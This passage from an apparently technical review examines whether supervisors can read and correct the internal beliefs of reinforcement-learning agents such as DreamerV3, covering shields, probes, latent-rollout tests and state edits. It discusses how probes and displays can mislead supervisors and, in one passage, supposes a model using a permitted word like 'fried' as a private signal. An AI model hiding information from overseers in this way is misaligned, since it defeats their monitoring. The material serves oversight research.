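which means that the beliefs and rules together logically imply that the target square has no wumpus.

Suppose there is no smell in the starting corner, so the squares above it and to its right are safe. The agent moves right and smells a wumpus. A wumpus must be in the next square to the right or in the square above, and the agent can't rule out either, so the shield blocks both moves. The agent goes back and tries the square above the corner instead. If there is no smell there, the square diagonally adjacent to the corner must be safe, and the agent can move there.

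Engesser and colleagues tested agents on a seven-by-seven grid with two wumpuses, training each version ten times. The shielded agent never ran into a wumpus and had the best overall score, measured as success rate minus death rate. As expected, it took more steps to reach the goal, since it has to make detours to gather proof. It cannot succeed in layouts where reaching the goal requires risk.

A supervisor can trace a blocked move to particular smells and rules, which makes this the most transparent of the four methods. But its beliefs have no degrees of certainty. In the Tiger task, no number of growls proves where the tiger is, so this shield would keep both doors closed forever while the agent lost 1 point of reward each time it listened. A more useful shield would let the agent open a door once the belief that it was safe passed a threshold such as 0.90, although the tiger would sometimes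 be behind it. That requires probabilities, like the exact posterior that Chattopadhayay and Halder compute for their language-model agents.

### What built-in meaning costs

All of these methods need human input that ordinary training does not. Roy and colleagues gave their decoder the true location of every tag, which is easy in a simulator. They leave open how accurate the reports would be with fewer labels or in unfamiliar conditions. Gao and colleagues needed a program to extract facts from the game's formulaic descriptions, although they did not train on the game's hidden state. Engesser and colleagues needed correct rules. If the wumpuses could move, the shield would keep treating a square as safe after a wumpus had walked into it.

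The loss of performance was mostly small. All the DaxDucks agents earned similarly high rewards, with or without CST. In TextWorld, the strict 4-billion-parameter model predicted the next observation as well as a model that read the whole history, and it did better nine steps ahead (0.570 against 0.505). However, the strict model needed 1.58 times as much computing time per training step as the leaky model, and about 18 times as much as the model that read the whole history.

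Mao and colleagues tested whether their models' reconstructed images were still good enough for the original controllers to act on. Using the version they recommend, the Lunar Lander controller was 91.5% accurate with exact labels and 84.5% accurate with the loosest ones. Poor labels can therefore damage the information an agent needs, as well as the display.

These are all small worlds whose designers knew in advance which facts would matter. Suppose a driving system's vocabulary includes cars, cyclists and pedestrians but not horses, and there is a loose horse behind the van. If every belief has to be expressed in that vocabulary, the system must leave the horse out or call it something else, and it may not brake correctly. If the system also has an unrestricted memory, it can remember the horse and brake, but the supervisor won't see why. Roy and colleagues chose the second arrangement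 because they think representations that help performance often conflict with those that help explanation. Mao and colleagues' one-stage version similarly reserves part of the latent state for physical quantities and leaves the rest free, so whatever the equations omit, such as other moving objects, goes into the part without names.

Permitted words can also carry hidden information. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the player has just walked from a bathroom into a corridor. The strict model correctly predicts a description of the corridor, but its written state also lists the player's cookbook as fried. This may be a simple mistake. However, one training reward favours facts whose removal would worsen the prediction, whether or not they are true, so a model could in principle earn it by using "fried" as a private signal for something else. Another reward favours states that list the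 facts in the predicted scene. This should keep most words close to their ordinary meanings, but the reward does not penalise additional facts. Direct labels, like the true duck locations in DaxDucks, tie words to their meanings more firmly, but only for facts that someone can record.

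## How closely learned states match the correct belief and the real world

Researchers can use a true label, such as the room a duck is in, to check whether an agent's report is right, but the label doesn't show how sure the agent should have been. After hearing one growl in the Tiger problem, an agent should be 85% sure that the tiger is on the side the growl came from, even if the tiger is really on the other side. To check an agent's confidence, researchers need a task small enough for a program to compute the correct belief by Bayes's rule. Tasks with camera images are closer to the systems people want to supervise, but in those tasks researchers can usually compare the learned state only with the true facts or with what happened next.

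### Two agents that learn from different signals

Kuo and colleagues trained pairs of agents, one reward-only and one predictive, on tasks where the correct belief can be computed. In both agents, a recurrent network of 256 units feeds a small layer called the bottleneck, and the policy chooses actions using only the bottleneck's output. All parts of the reward-only agent learn from reward. The predictive agent has two more networks, which predict the next observation and the next reward. Its recurrent network and bottleneck learn by maximising an evidence lower bound (ELBO), and only its policy learns from reward. Its bottleneck outputs the means and variances of a Gaussian distribution, which the policy receives directly, whereas DreamerV3's policy receives a sample.

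There were six kinds of task:

- a two-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with fixed but unknown chances of paying out
- a dynamic bandit, where each lever's chance of paying out switches at random between two values
- the Tiger task, with listening right 80% or 70% of the time
- a dynamic Tiger task, where the tiger may change sides at every step
- an "oracle" bandit, where one lever pays little but shows which of ten others is best
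- a cart that must work out from noisy rewards which of two points on a track is its goal

The paper's detailed description of the dynamic Tiger task gives the tiger a 10% chance of changing sides at each step, but one figure caption gives 90%.

Both agents learned to act almost optimally on most of these tasks, so a difference in skill cannot explain the differences between their internal states. The exceptions were the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy and the oracle bandit, where only the predictive agent came close to the best possible return. Each episode of the oracle bandit has six pulls. The best lever gives a reward of 5, the other nine give 1, and the oracle gives a tenth of the best lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means lever 3 is best. Ignoring the discount factor, an agent that pulls the oracle once and then the best lever five times gets an average total reward of 25.55,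 compared with about 14.4 for searching without the oracle. The reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle first but did not consistently use the result to choose a lever.

### Translating states in both directions

To compare the agents' states with the correct beliefs, Kuo and colleagues used a method called state-machine simulation. It comes from Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, who adapted it from theoretical computer science. A state machine has a rule $g$ that updates its state after each input and a rule $f$ that produces an output. An agent with a memory is one such machine. A program that keeps the correct belief and acts optimally on it is another. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if a function $\phi$ translates each state $s$ of $N$ into a state of $M$ such that, for every input $x$,

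$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big) = g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

For one machine to simulate another, translating a state before or after updating it must give the same result, and both machines must produce the same output. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Learned agents can meet these conditions only approximately, so Kuo and colleagues measured two kinds of error on new episodes. They used translator networks to turn agent states into correct beliefs, or the reverse. State dissimilarity is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the states they should match. Output dissimilarity is the difference in return between one machine acting from translated states and the other acting from its own states.

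This Tiger agent stores the lead of left growls over right and the total number of growls. Its state is (2, 2) after "left, left" and (2, 4) after "left, right, left, left". The correct belief is 0.97 both times, so translating the agent's state into the belief is easy. Translating the belief back into a state is harder because 0.97 corresponds to both states. If the two histories are equally common, the best translation is (2, 3), which gives a state dissimilarity of 0.5. The agent would still open the right-hand door from (2, 3), so the output dissimilarity is zero. A positive state dissimilarity with zero output dissimilarity indicates an agent that acts well but remembers more than it needs.

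The table gives state dissimilarities for the trained bottlenecks, in hundredths. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Task | Agent to belief: reward-only | Agent to belief: predictive | Belief to agent: reward-only | Belief to agent: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical levers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
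| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agent has the lower error in every row when translating from the correct belief to the agent's state. Results are mixed in the other direction, from the agent's state to the belief, which is how a probe works. Predictive training made the correct belief much easier to recover in the oracle bandit, and easier in the two-armed bandit and the cart task. In the Tiger tasks, a translator recovered the belief at least as well from the reward-only agent, so training the agent to predict would not have helped a supervisor who only wanted a probe for the tiger's side. The predictive agent's advantage was that its bottleneck held less information besides the belief.

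Even that advantage is hard to measure exactly, because errors in translating from belief to agent, like squared distances between embeddings, depend on the scale of each agent's states. Mikulik and colleagues scaled the states to equal variance before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues do not mention doing so. Output dissimilarity avoids the problem because it is a difference in reward. From belief to agent, it was 3.26 for the predictive agent and 12.01 for the reward-only agent in the oracle bandit, but the gap was much smaller in the Tiger task with 80% accuracy, at 2.26 and 3.03.

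### What produced the closer match

The reward-only and predictive agents had bottlenecks of the same size, so a lack of space does not explain why the predictive agent's state was more compact. Kuo and colleagues also varied the predictive agent's bottleneck from 1 to 32 units in the oracle bandit. All four dissimilarities stayed low at every size above two units.

They then tested the KL penalty by removing it. In this agent the prior is the previous posterior, so the penalty discourages belief changes that do not improve prediction. Without it, the error in translating from agent to belief rose from 1.77 to 4.21 in the two-armed bandit and from 0.08 to 24.4 in the oracle bandit. But in the dynamic bandit with identical levers, the error in translating from belief to agent fell from 1.09 to 0.45. In the cart task it fell from 13.16 to 3.22, even though the correct belief became harder to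 recover. The penalty helped on most tasks but did not reliably make the state more compact.

Kuo and colleagues also trained the predictive agent's recurrent network on both reward and prediction. Adding reward helped slightly in the two-armed bandit and gave no consistent gain in other tasks, which suggests that most of the match with the correct belief came from prediction.

A belief learned by prediction might also carry over better to new conditions. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% listening accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, close to the best possible, and the reward-only agent's was −25.56. However, the reward-only agent had not mastered the 70% version, so some of the gap may have existed before the accuracy changed.

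A good return also doesn't show that the agent's beliefs were accurate in the new conditions. If the tiger stays still and listening is 80% accurate, two growls on the same side justify a belief of 0.94 that the tiger is there. An agent that still assumed 70% accuracy would reach only 0.84. It might listen more often than necessary and still do fairly well, but a supervisor would see a read-out that was ten percentage points too low.

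### Probes that do the inference themselves

Kuo and colleagues also examined the recurrent layers that feed the bottlenecks. In the two-armed bandit, a translator could recover the correct belief from these layers with little error even before the agents were trained. Mikulik and colleagues had seen the same in their networks, where state dissimilarity was often no lower after training than before.

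A recurrent network with random connections tends to send different histories to different states. After four growls there are 16 possible histories but only five possible values of the lead, so there are only five correct beliefs. If the network gives each history its own state, the state is a record of the growls, and a flexible translator can do the inference itself by learning which belief belongs to which state.

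Training did not remove this excess detail from the recurrent layers. In the Tiger task with 80% accuracy, the error in translating from agent to belief was 0.03 for the reward-only agent and 0.06 for the predictive one. Translating from belief to agent gave errors of 24.95 and 28.31, respectively. Successful decoding alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has formed a belief.

A probe can mislead a supervisor by showing what an agent ought to believe instead of what it believes. Suppose an agent overreacts to evidence and becomes 97% confident after a single growl, when the correct figure is 85%. If its memory still records the growl, a flexible probe trained on correct beliefs will output 85%, and the supervisor will not see the error. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network and comparing the results would show how much the agent's training contributed.

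### Remembered walls and visible balls

Dreamer-style models work in settings where no one has computed the exact belief, so researchers have mostly tested whether true facts about the environment can be recovered from the models' states. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Memory Maze, in which an agent sees a random maze from a first-person view and must keep returning to coloured objects. Most of the maze is out of sight at any moment, so its layout can be recovered from the model's state only if the model has remembered it.

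The tests included the RSSM from DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor. Pasukonis and colleagues trained it on recorded walks through the mazes, froze it, and fitted a probe to predict which squares were walls. In the smallest maze, the best version of the RSSM got 94.0% of squares right, compared with 84.1% for a model without memory and 80.8% for always giving the most common answer for each square. In the largest maze, the RSSM got 80.5%, barely above the 78.7% for the model without memory. So the same architecture can hold an almost complete map of a small maze but very little of a large one.

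The probe was a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, because a linear probe could not extract the layout. Pasukonis and colleagues acknowledge that such a powerful probe might extract anything from a record of the past, but they present evidence that it did not. Its poor results in the large maze also suggest this. The score covers only the second half of each episode, when a model with perfect memory could already know every wall. It therefore measures whether the model remembers what it has seen, but not whether it is suitably unsure about rooms it has not visited.

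Zhang probed IRIS and DIAMOND, which work quite differently from an RSSM. IRIS predicts image codes with a transformer, and DIAMOND generates images by diffusion. An $R^2$ of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In *Breakout*, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, but its vertical position with only 0.58 and 0.57. Probes recovered the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly from both models.

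Comparisons with raw pixels and untrained models help separate what the models learned from what was already easy to read. A linear probe on raw pixels also recovered the paddle and the score almost perfectly, so recovering them from either trained model is little evidence of what it learned. The pixel probe failed on the ball, with an $R^2$ of −1.31 for horizontal position, as did a probe on an untrained model. Training had therefore made the ball's position much easier to read.

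In IRIS, the part that encodes a single image, before the transformer, gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer raised this by only 0.02.

### Correct states, wrong forecasts

A supervisor who watches an imagined rollout needs the model to predict how the world will change, and probing the present state does not test this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if its latent state preserves the full state of the environment and its prediction of the next latent state matches the encoding of the next observation.

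They measure the second condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model starts from the beginning of a recorded episode and predicts $H$ steps ahead using the recorded actions but no new observations. The predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ is then compared with $z_H$, the state the model infers when it does receive the observations:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

A faithful model scores 100% on LRC at every horizon. A high LRC does not by itself show that a model is faithful, because a model that discarded most information could also have easily predicted latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore combine LRC with probes.

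Probe accuracy can stay perfect while LRC falls, as in one test where a planner had the exact CartPole state but noisy predictions. New observations correct a model's estimate of the present state, but they don't correct errors during a rollout. Suppose a model's estimate of the pole's angle is exact, but its estimate of the pole's speed is off by 10 degrees per second. A probe of the present angle would show no error, but the angle predicted for 0.6 seconds later would be off by about 6 degrees, even with no other errors.

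The learned models represented velocity less accurately than position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on a pendulum, CartPole and a two-jointed arm. They express each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%, and velocity errors were between 3 and 22%.

For CartPole, a DreamerV3 agent that received the exact physical state as input had an LRC of 95.2% after 10 steps (a fraction of a second) and 81.9% after 30. With camera images as input, LRC after 10 steps was 63.8%, and the velocity error rose from 2.28% to 9.51%. Some of this decline might be reasonable uncertainty, since a single image does not show how fast the pole is moving. But when the researchers supplied the true velocities along with the images, LRC fell further, to 37.9%. They suggest this may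 be because the velocities reached the posterior but not the prior.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images even when they forecast poorly, with low LRC in their 30-step rollouts. For a larger version of TD-MPC2, trained on 30 control tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps had no detectable relationship (rank correlation across tasks −0.11, $p = 0.56$). On several tasks, including most of those with a walking robot, it earned almost the maximum reward even though its LRC was close to zero. Conversely, LeWorldModel had an LRC of 96.7% after 10 steps of CartPole from images, but planning with it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the physical state.

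These are simple, deterministic tasks, chosen so that a failure would be hard to excuse. LRC would need changing before it could be used to judge beliefs about chance events. Suppose a perfect Tiger model starts with a belief of 0.50 and predicts what its belief will be after one growl. The new belief will be either 0.85 or 0.15, with equal probability, so the average forecast is 0.50 in every episode. This is no better than guessing the mean, so the perfect model's LRC is zero. A fair test would compare the whole range of predicted beliefs with the range that occurs.

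### Facts that fade in imagined rollouts

A world model's state can become less accurate about a particular fact during a rollout. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained an RSSM in the CARLA driving simulator with an extra output for detecting whether an obstacle was ahead. They scored this output by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scene with an obstacle above a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 when the model had the current image, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen.

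The planner, which chose actions using imagined states, avoided all 28 obstacles when it had special access to their coordinates and several hand-written aids, but none without that access. Disagreement among five networks that predicted the next state did not work as a warning either, since it distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones at about chance level.

Kwon and colleagues trained only one model. They trained its obstacle output on states informed by observations, so the output might have been inaccurate on imagined states even if those states still contained the information. They argue that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step rather than a steady decline, but the mismatch could grow as a rollout drifts from the states used in training. They also had no record of whether an obstacle would still have been ahead at each imagined step. Training a new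 probe on imagined states labelled with the correct answers would help to distinguish lost information from a poor probe.

Warnings based on uncertainty may be more useful in familiar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement among five models tracked the size of their prediction errors fairly well in situations like those in training, with a rank correlation of 0.68. For random behaviour, the correlation was 0.03.

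An agent's own behaviour can also hide weaknesses in its world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* examines the frozen world models of five agents, including DreamerV3. Rollouts looked consistent when the agents' original policies chose the actions, but when an independently trained player chose them, balls disappeared, changed direction for no reason or passed through paddles. A supervisor who only watched an agent's usual plans might therefore miss these errors, then be misled when using the model to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently.

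The same paper also reports results for new policies trained entirely inside the frozen models. In the real game of *Pong*, where the lowest possible score is −21, DreamerV3's original policy scored −5.5 and the new one scored −20.9. The new policy did worse than the original in 23 of 26 Atari games. This may be because the original policy and model adapted to new experience together, so the model only needed to be accurate around the policy's current behaviour. Consistent with this, freezing DreamerV3's model partway through training made the agent worse, although not all the other agents showed the same effect.

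Vakalis tested "what if" questions more directly by applying the same actions in the simulator and in the model, from the same starting point. In a task with a running robot, a linear probe read the robot's current speed from three LeWorldModel checkpoints with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. But the models' predictions of how an action would affect speed five steps later had an $R^2$ between −6.3 and −3.4, and were less accurate than predicting no effect.

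The latent state as a whole still changed in roughly the right direction. The error was mostly in the part that carried speed, where the predicted change was about twice as large as it should have been and almost unrelated to the real one. Five models with another architecture, PreJEPA, failed less badly, but their predictions were still worse than readings taken from the real outcomes. For LeWorldModel, even readings from the real outcomes captured the actions' effects only weakly, with an $R^2$ below 0.2, so the exact size of its failure is uncertain.

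Vakalis tested whether a linear probe could read the current facts of the task from different parts of DreamerV3's state, but did not test the model's predictions. Only the raw scores from which the model computes the posterior probabilities of $z$ passed at all four checkpoints. The sampled $z$, the memory $h$ and the two together failed every time. A nonlinear probe might have done better, but a supervisor should not assume that facts readable from the posterior are equally readable from the sample that the policy receives.

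### Comparing Dreamer with an exact belief

None of these experiments combines a Dreamer-sized model, facts that are really hidden, and a known correct belief. The duck-finding task DaxDucks could provide all three. The agent sees a 3D building from the inside, but a program can track the correct belief exactly, because four tags in four rooms have only 24 possible arrangements.

Suppose the agent has seen the "dax" in the red room and the "gavagai" in the blue room. Before the next trial, the game shuffles the tags with probability 0.1. If a shuffle makes every arrangement equally likely, the probability that the dax is still in the red room is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.925$. The agent then looks in the blue room.

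| What the agent finds in the blue room | Correct probability that the dax is in the red room |
|---|---|
| It has not looked yet | 0.925 |
| The gavagai, as before | 0.98 |
| The "kleeg" | 0.33 |

Finding the gavagai makes a shuffle less likely, while finding the kleeg proves that one happened. The belief about the red room should therefore change even though the agent hasn't looked inside it again. A model that stored only the last place the dax was seen would give the same answer in all three cases.

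Researchers could train DreamerV3 on this task in the usual way and have it imagine walking into the red room a thousand times from each of these situations. If its belief is correct, the dax should appear in about 925, 980 and 330 of the rollouts. If the decoded tags are legible, researchers could count these rollouts without using a probe, which might do the inference itself. Where the rollouts are wrong, they could fit a probe to the same latent states, with an untrained network for comparison, to test whether the information is still present.

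The translation from belief to agent would need adjusting, because DreamerV3's state must also hold visible details such as the agent's position and the colour of the walls. The translator would have to receive those details along with the 24 probabilities, or they would be counted as unnecessary memory. Finally, the researchers could raise the chance of a shuffle to 0.5 without retraining the agent. The correct probability before looking would fall to 0.625, and a model that still showed the dax in 925 out of 1,000 rollouts would be using the old rule it had learned.

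If the counts matched the exact probabilities in the original task, that would be strong evidence that prediction can produce correct beliefs in a model of this size. If the rollouts were wrong but a probe succeeded only on the trained model, the model's latent state would hold useful information that its forecasts did not use properly. If both the rollouts and the probe failed, that would favour building the hidden facts into the state from the start.

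## Whether the state people read is the one that drives behaviour

An agent's rollouts could match the correct probabilities exactly even if its policy did not use those probabilities to choose actions. A correlation between beliefs and actions cannot rule this out, so researchers change the belief directly and check whether the agent's actions change.

### Changing the state and nothing else

Suppose a Tiger agent has one action left and has heard two growls from the left. Its latent state implies a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, and it is about to open the right-hand door. An experimenter edits the state so that it implies 0.03, but keeps the network's weights, the sounds the agent has heard and the random draws the same. The draws have to be fixed because DreamerV3 samples both $z$ and its actions, so two runs from identical states can differ by chance. Any difference between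 the edited and unedited runs must then come from the edit.

The experimenter can look for that difference in the model's predictions or in the agent's actions:

$$\Delta_{\text{prediction}} = \mathbb{E}\big[g(o_{t+1:t+H}) \mid s', a_{t:t+H-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(o_{t+1:t+H}) \mid s, a_{t:t+H-1}\big]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{action}} = \pi(a^* \mid s') - \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the original latent state, $s'$ is the edited one, $g$ is any score of the predicted observations, and $a^*$ is the appropriate action under the new belief. The first formula uses the same actions with and without the edit, so it measures only the world model's response, while the second measures only the policy's. In the Tiger example, the predicted probability of another growl from the left should fall from 0.83 to 0.17, and the probability of opening the left-hand door should rise from almost 0 to almost 1.

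An edit can change an agent's forecast without changing its action, or vice versa. For example, editing the running count in $h$ could reverse the forecast of the agent that always listens twice and then opens the door opposite the latest growl. But if $z$ still records a growl from the left, that agent will open the same door as before.

| Does the forecast change? | Does the action change? | Likely explanations |
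|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The world model and the policy both use the edited information |
| Yes | No | The policy relies on something else, or the same action is still best |
| No | Yes | The policy uses information that these forecasts do not, or the edit disrupted the agent |
| No | No | The edited part matters little here, or the edit was too small |

A large edit can disrupt the agent by producing a state unlike any it met in training. A random edit of the same size helps check for this. If the random edit changes the agent's behaviour just as much, the content of the original edit probably did not matter.

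### Correcting DreamerV3's predictions

Yao and colleagues measured effects on predictions in the world models DreamerV3, DIAMOND and the transformer-based STORM. The tasks were Crafter, Cartpole and CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. In each DreamerV3 test, the model received 64 real frames and then predicted four more without new observations. During the next prediction, the researchers edited the 512 scores used to compute the prior over $z$ but left $h$ unchanged at that step. The model then predicted another eight frames without further edits.

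The reference edit replaces the 512 scores with those the model computes when it has the real image, which in effect swaps the prior for the posterior at a single step. The study also includes ten fitted editors, which learn from examples how to correct the scores. Most take a description of what the frame should show, such as the kind of tile in each square of Crafter, and compute the change to the scores from it. This is close to what a supervisor would want, which is to state a fact and have the model update to match it.

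The table shows how many points each edit added to the accuracy of DreamerV3's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each task has its own measure of accuracy, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Reference edit, at once | Reference edit, next eight steps | Best fitted editor, at once | Best fitted editor, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
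| Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 2.57 | 3.22 |
| CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, so the edited scores influence what the models predict. The content of the edit also mattered, because in Crafter the immediate gain of 2.71 became a loss of 0.48 when the reference image came from eight steps earlier.

In Crafter, the fitted editors improved DreamerV3's results only slightly, if at all. The two best results come from different editors, and both have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. One editor uses a probe in reverse, calculating which change to the scores would make the probe output the desired facts. It did not clearly improve DreamerV3's results in any task, although it helped STORM in Crafter. A probe that can read a fact may therefore be a poor tool for changing it.

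Part of the trouble was a shortage of examples, as the Crafter editors learned from only 15 events. Across all models and tasks, 68 of 90 fitted editors had smaller lasting gains on new episodes than on the ones used to tune them, and 25 helped on the tuning episodes but did harm on new ones. With more data, the editors might come closer to the reference edit.

In Cartpole, an editor called LoReFT beat the reference edit by a wide margin. LoReFT shifts the state along a small set of directions, learned here by reducing the error in the predicted image. It gained 3.22 points over the next eight steps, compared with 1.18 for a reference edit scaled to the same size and 0.24 for a random edit of that size, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the gain.

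Yao and colleagues do not identify which feature of the state LoReFT used. But an edit that improves predictions more than the real observation does is probably doing something besides correcting the model's belief about the scene. It might be compensating for an error in $h$ or the decoder. Better predictions after an edit are therefore weak evidence that the new belief is more accurate.

This kind of test also requires the decoded images to show the fact being tested. Yao and colleagues had planned to include *Breakout*, but their detector found the ball in none of the 1,992 frames that DreamerV3 predicted over the scoring period, so they could not measure whether an edit had put the ball in the right place. A supervisor watching the same rollouts would probably not have found the ball either.

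### Where a correction lasts

To find out which part of the state carries a correction forward, Yao and colleagues applied an edit, let the model advance one step, and then reset either $z$ or $h$ to the value it would have had without the edit. They measured how much of the gain remained 9 to 24 steps after the edit. These are the results for the reference edit in DreamerV3:

| Task | Gain with no reset | Gain after resetting $z$ | Gain after resetting $h$ |
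|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| CoinRun | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Resetting $z$ made little difference, but resetting $h$ removed most of the gain. By the time of the reset, $h$ has already been updated with the edited sample of $z$, so the correction remains in $h$ and every later prediction still uses it.

The other architectures behaved differently. In DIAMOND, which has no recurrent memory, most of the lasting effect came from the newest generated frame. In STORM, both the latest latent state and the stored history contributed.

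These results suggest that a display built from $z$ alone can mislead a supervisor. After the reset, the edited and unedited rollouts had the same $z$, so such a display would have shown no difference between them, but in Cartpole their later predictions still differed by 1.09 points on average. A supervisor could also correct a mistake in $z$ after it had entered $h$, see the display return to normal, and not realise that the forecasts were still wrong.

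Showing people $h$ as well as $z$ is not easy, because Vakalis's linear probes could recover current facts from the scores behind the posterior over $z$ but not from $h$. Corrections may therefore last the shortest time in the part of the state that is easiest to read. Rollouts avoid this problem because the model generates them from $h$ and $z$ together.

The reset has a weakness, because it combines an old $z$ with a new $h$, a mixture the model might never produce. Yao and colleagues checked this in Cartpole by resetting $h$ after a random edit of the same size. The random edit with the reset changed the later score by only 0.15 points, compared with 1.10 for the reference edit, so the mixture alone does not explain the loss.

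A correction might also last a different length of time in real play, because an acting agent receives a new observation at every step, while the rollouts in this study received none. A false belief about something in view would probably soon disappear, but one about the cyclist behind the van could last much longer because nothing on camera contradicts it.

Yao and colleagues fixed the actions in advance, so it is unknown whether a correction worth 1.24 points in Crafter would have changed only the pictures or also what the agent did next.

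### Editing behaviour through the weights

Other researchers have changed agents' behaviour by editing weights instead of beliefs. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched for small subnetworks ("circuits") that store information in memory and use it to act. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full performance on their tasks. Sobotka then used the circuits to modify the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%.

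This is much stronger evidence of control over behaviour than the experiments on predictions provide. It also suggests that people may need to examine only a small part of DreamerV3's network to understand its memory. However, a circuit's good performance does not prove that the full agent relies on that circuit, because choosing which weights to keep can add skill by itself. Sobotka found that the circuits also improved undertrained models when used as masks, which switch off all the other weights.

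A successful edit of this kind does not show that the agent's belief has changed either. An engineer could alter a Tiger agent's policy so that it opened the left-hand door after two growls from the left, even though its world model still gave a probability of 0.97 that the tiger was behind that door. To find out whether the edit had changed the belief or only the policy, the engineer would have to compare rollouts from before and after the edit.

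Weight edits also change how the agent acts in every later episode, which is useful for removing a bad habit. But a supervisor who sees that the agent has missed one cyclist needs to change one belief for a few seconds, without changing how the agent responds to cyclists in general.

Some of what drives an agent may not appear in its latent state. *Searching for Goals* describes attempts to redirect an agent in Craftax, a game based on Crafter. Editing the agent's weights worked better than changing the internal representations that probes had found. One possible reason is that the agent's goals are in the weights that evaluate its options, rather than in the state that changes from moment to moment. If so, even a complete and accurate display of the agent's state would not show its goals.

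Conversely, a policy can respond to details of its memory that don't affect the correct belief. In *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues compared agents in games that have both a fully observable and a partially observable version. They found value functions (estimates of future reward) that spread credit over irrelevant parts of the history. A Tiger agent with this fault might value the same door differently after "left, left" and "left, right, left, left", even though the belief is the same in both cases. A display of the belief could not explain why the agent acted differently.

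### A sound world model with a failing policy

An agent can also lose a skill while its world model keeps the knowledge behind it. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid worlds in turn. The tasks were to unlock a door with a key, find the gap in a wall, get past lava, and walk through two rooms. While the agent learned each new task, it no longer acted in the earlier ones, but its world model kept training on recordings of them. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* had proposed this kind of training in 2022 to stop the world model from forgetting.

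In all three training runs, the agent largely lost the second skill, finding the gap in the wall. Its average return on that task fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, all below the passing mark of 0.6. The agent kept the other three skills, with returns of about 0.8 or higher.

Nijjer had expected the world model to forget the task's rewards, and tested this by comparing its predicted reward at moments of success with its predicted reward at moments without success. The gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as large as when the agent first learned the task. The model also still correctly predicted when episodes would end. In recordings of the degraded policy, it did not predict success when the policy failed.

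Nijjer then froze the whole world model and retrained only the policy, using imagined rollouts and no new experience. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning did not restore the skill reliably in any of the three runs. In one, the return reached 0.84 and then fell to 0.38. Training the policy instead to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined attempts restored the skill in all three, with returns of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85.

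This intervention works in the other direction, changing the policy while holding the world model fixed. The skill came back, so the fault must have been in the policy. A supervisor who had blamed the agent's knowledge and collected more training data for the world model would have been fixing the wrong part.

A display of the world model's reward forecasts would have given no warning. The critic's estimates would have falsely reassured people, since the average value it gave to states from earlier tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91 during training. A better check would be to let the current policy choose the actions in imagined rollouts and count how many reach the goal. Because the model could recognise failure, these rollouts should show the policy's mistakes if they are long enough.

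Nijjer's tests cover rewards, the ends of episodes and estimated values, not beliefs about hidden objects. They are also small, with three runs, one task order and a 17-million-parameter model. But they show that a DreamerV3 agent can forecast well and still act badly, even when no one designed it to ignore its world model's predictions.

In the same experiment, the latent space drifted as training continued, so the same scene no longer produced the same numbers. The parts of the world model that were still training adapted to the drift, but the frozen parts did not. A supervisor's probe is usually frozen, so it could become inaccurate even though the model had lost no information. People would need to refit the probe, or at least retest it, whenever the agent trained further.

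Bad actions can also come from a bad world model. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, studied DreamerV3 in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and rarely receives a reward. The model predicted rewards about 50 times higher than the real ones, and the agent failed the task. To an observer, this agent and Nijjer's would look alike, because both fail to reach their goal. A supervisor could tell them apart by comparing predicted and real rewards, and would then know whether to repair the model or the policy.

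### Editing a displayed belief

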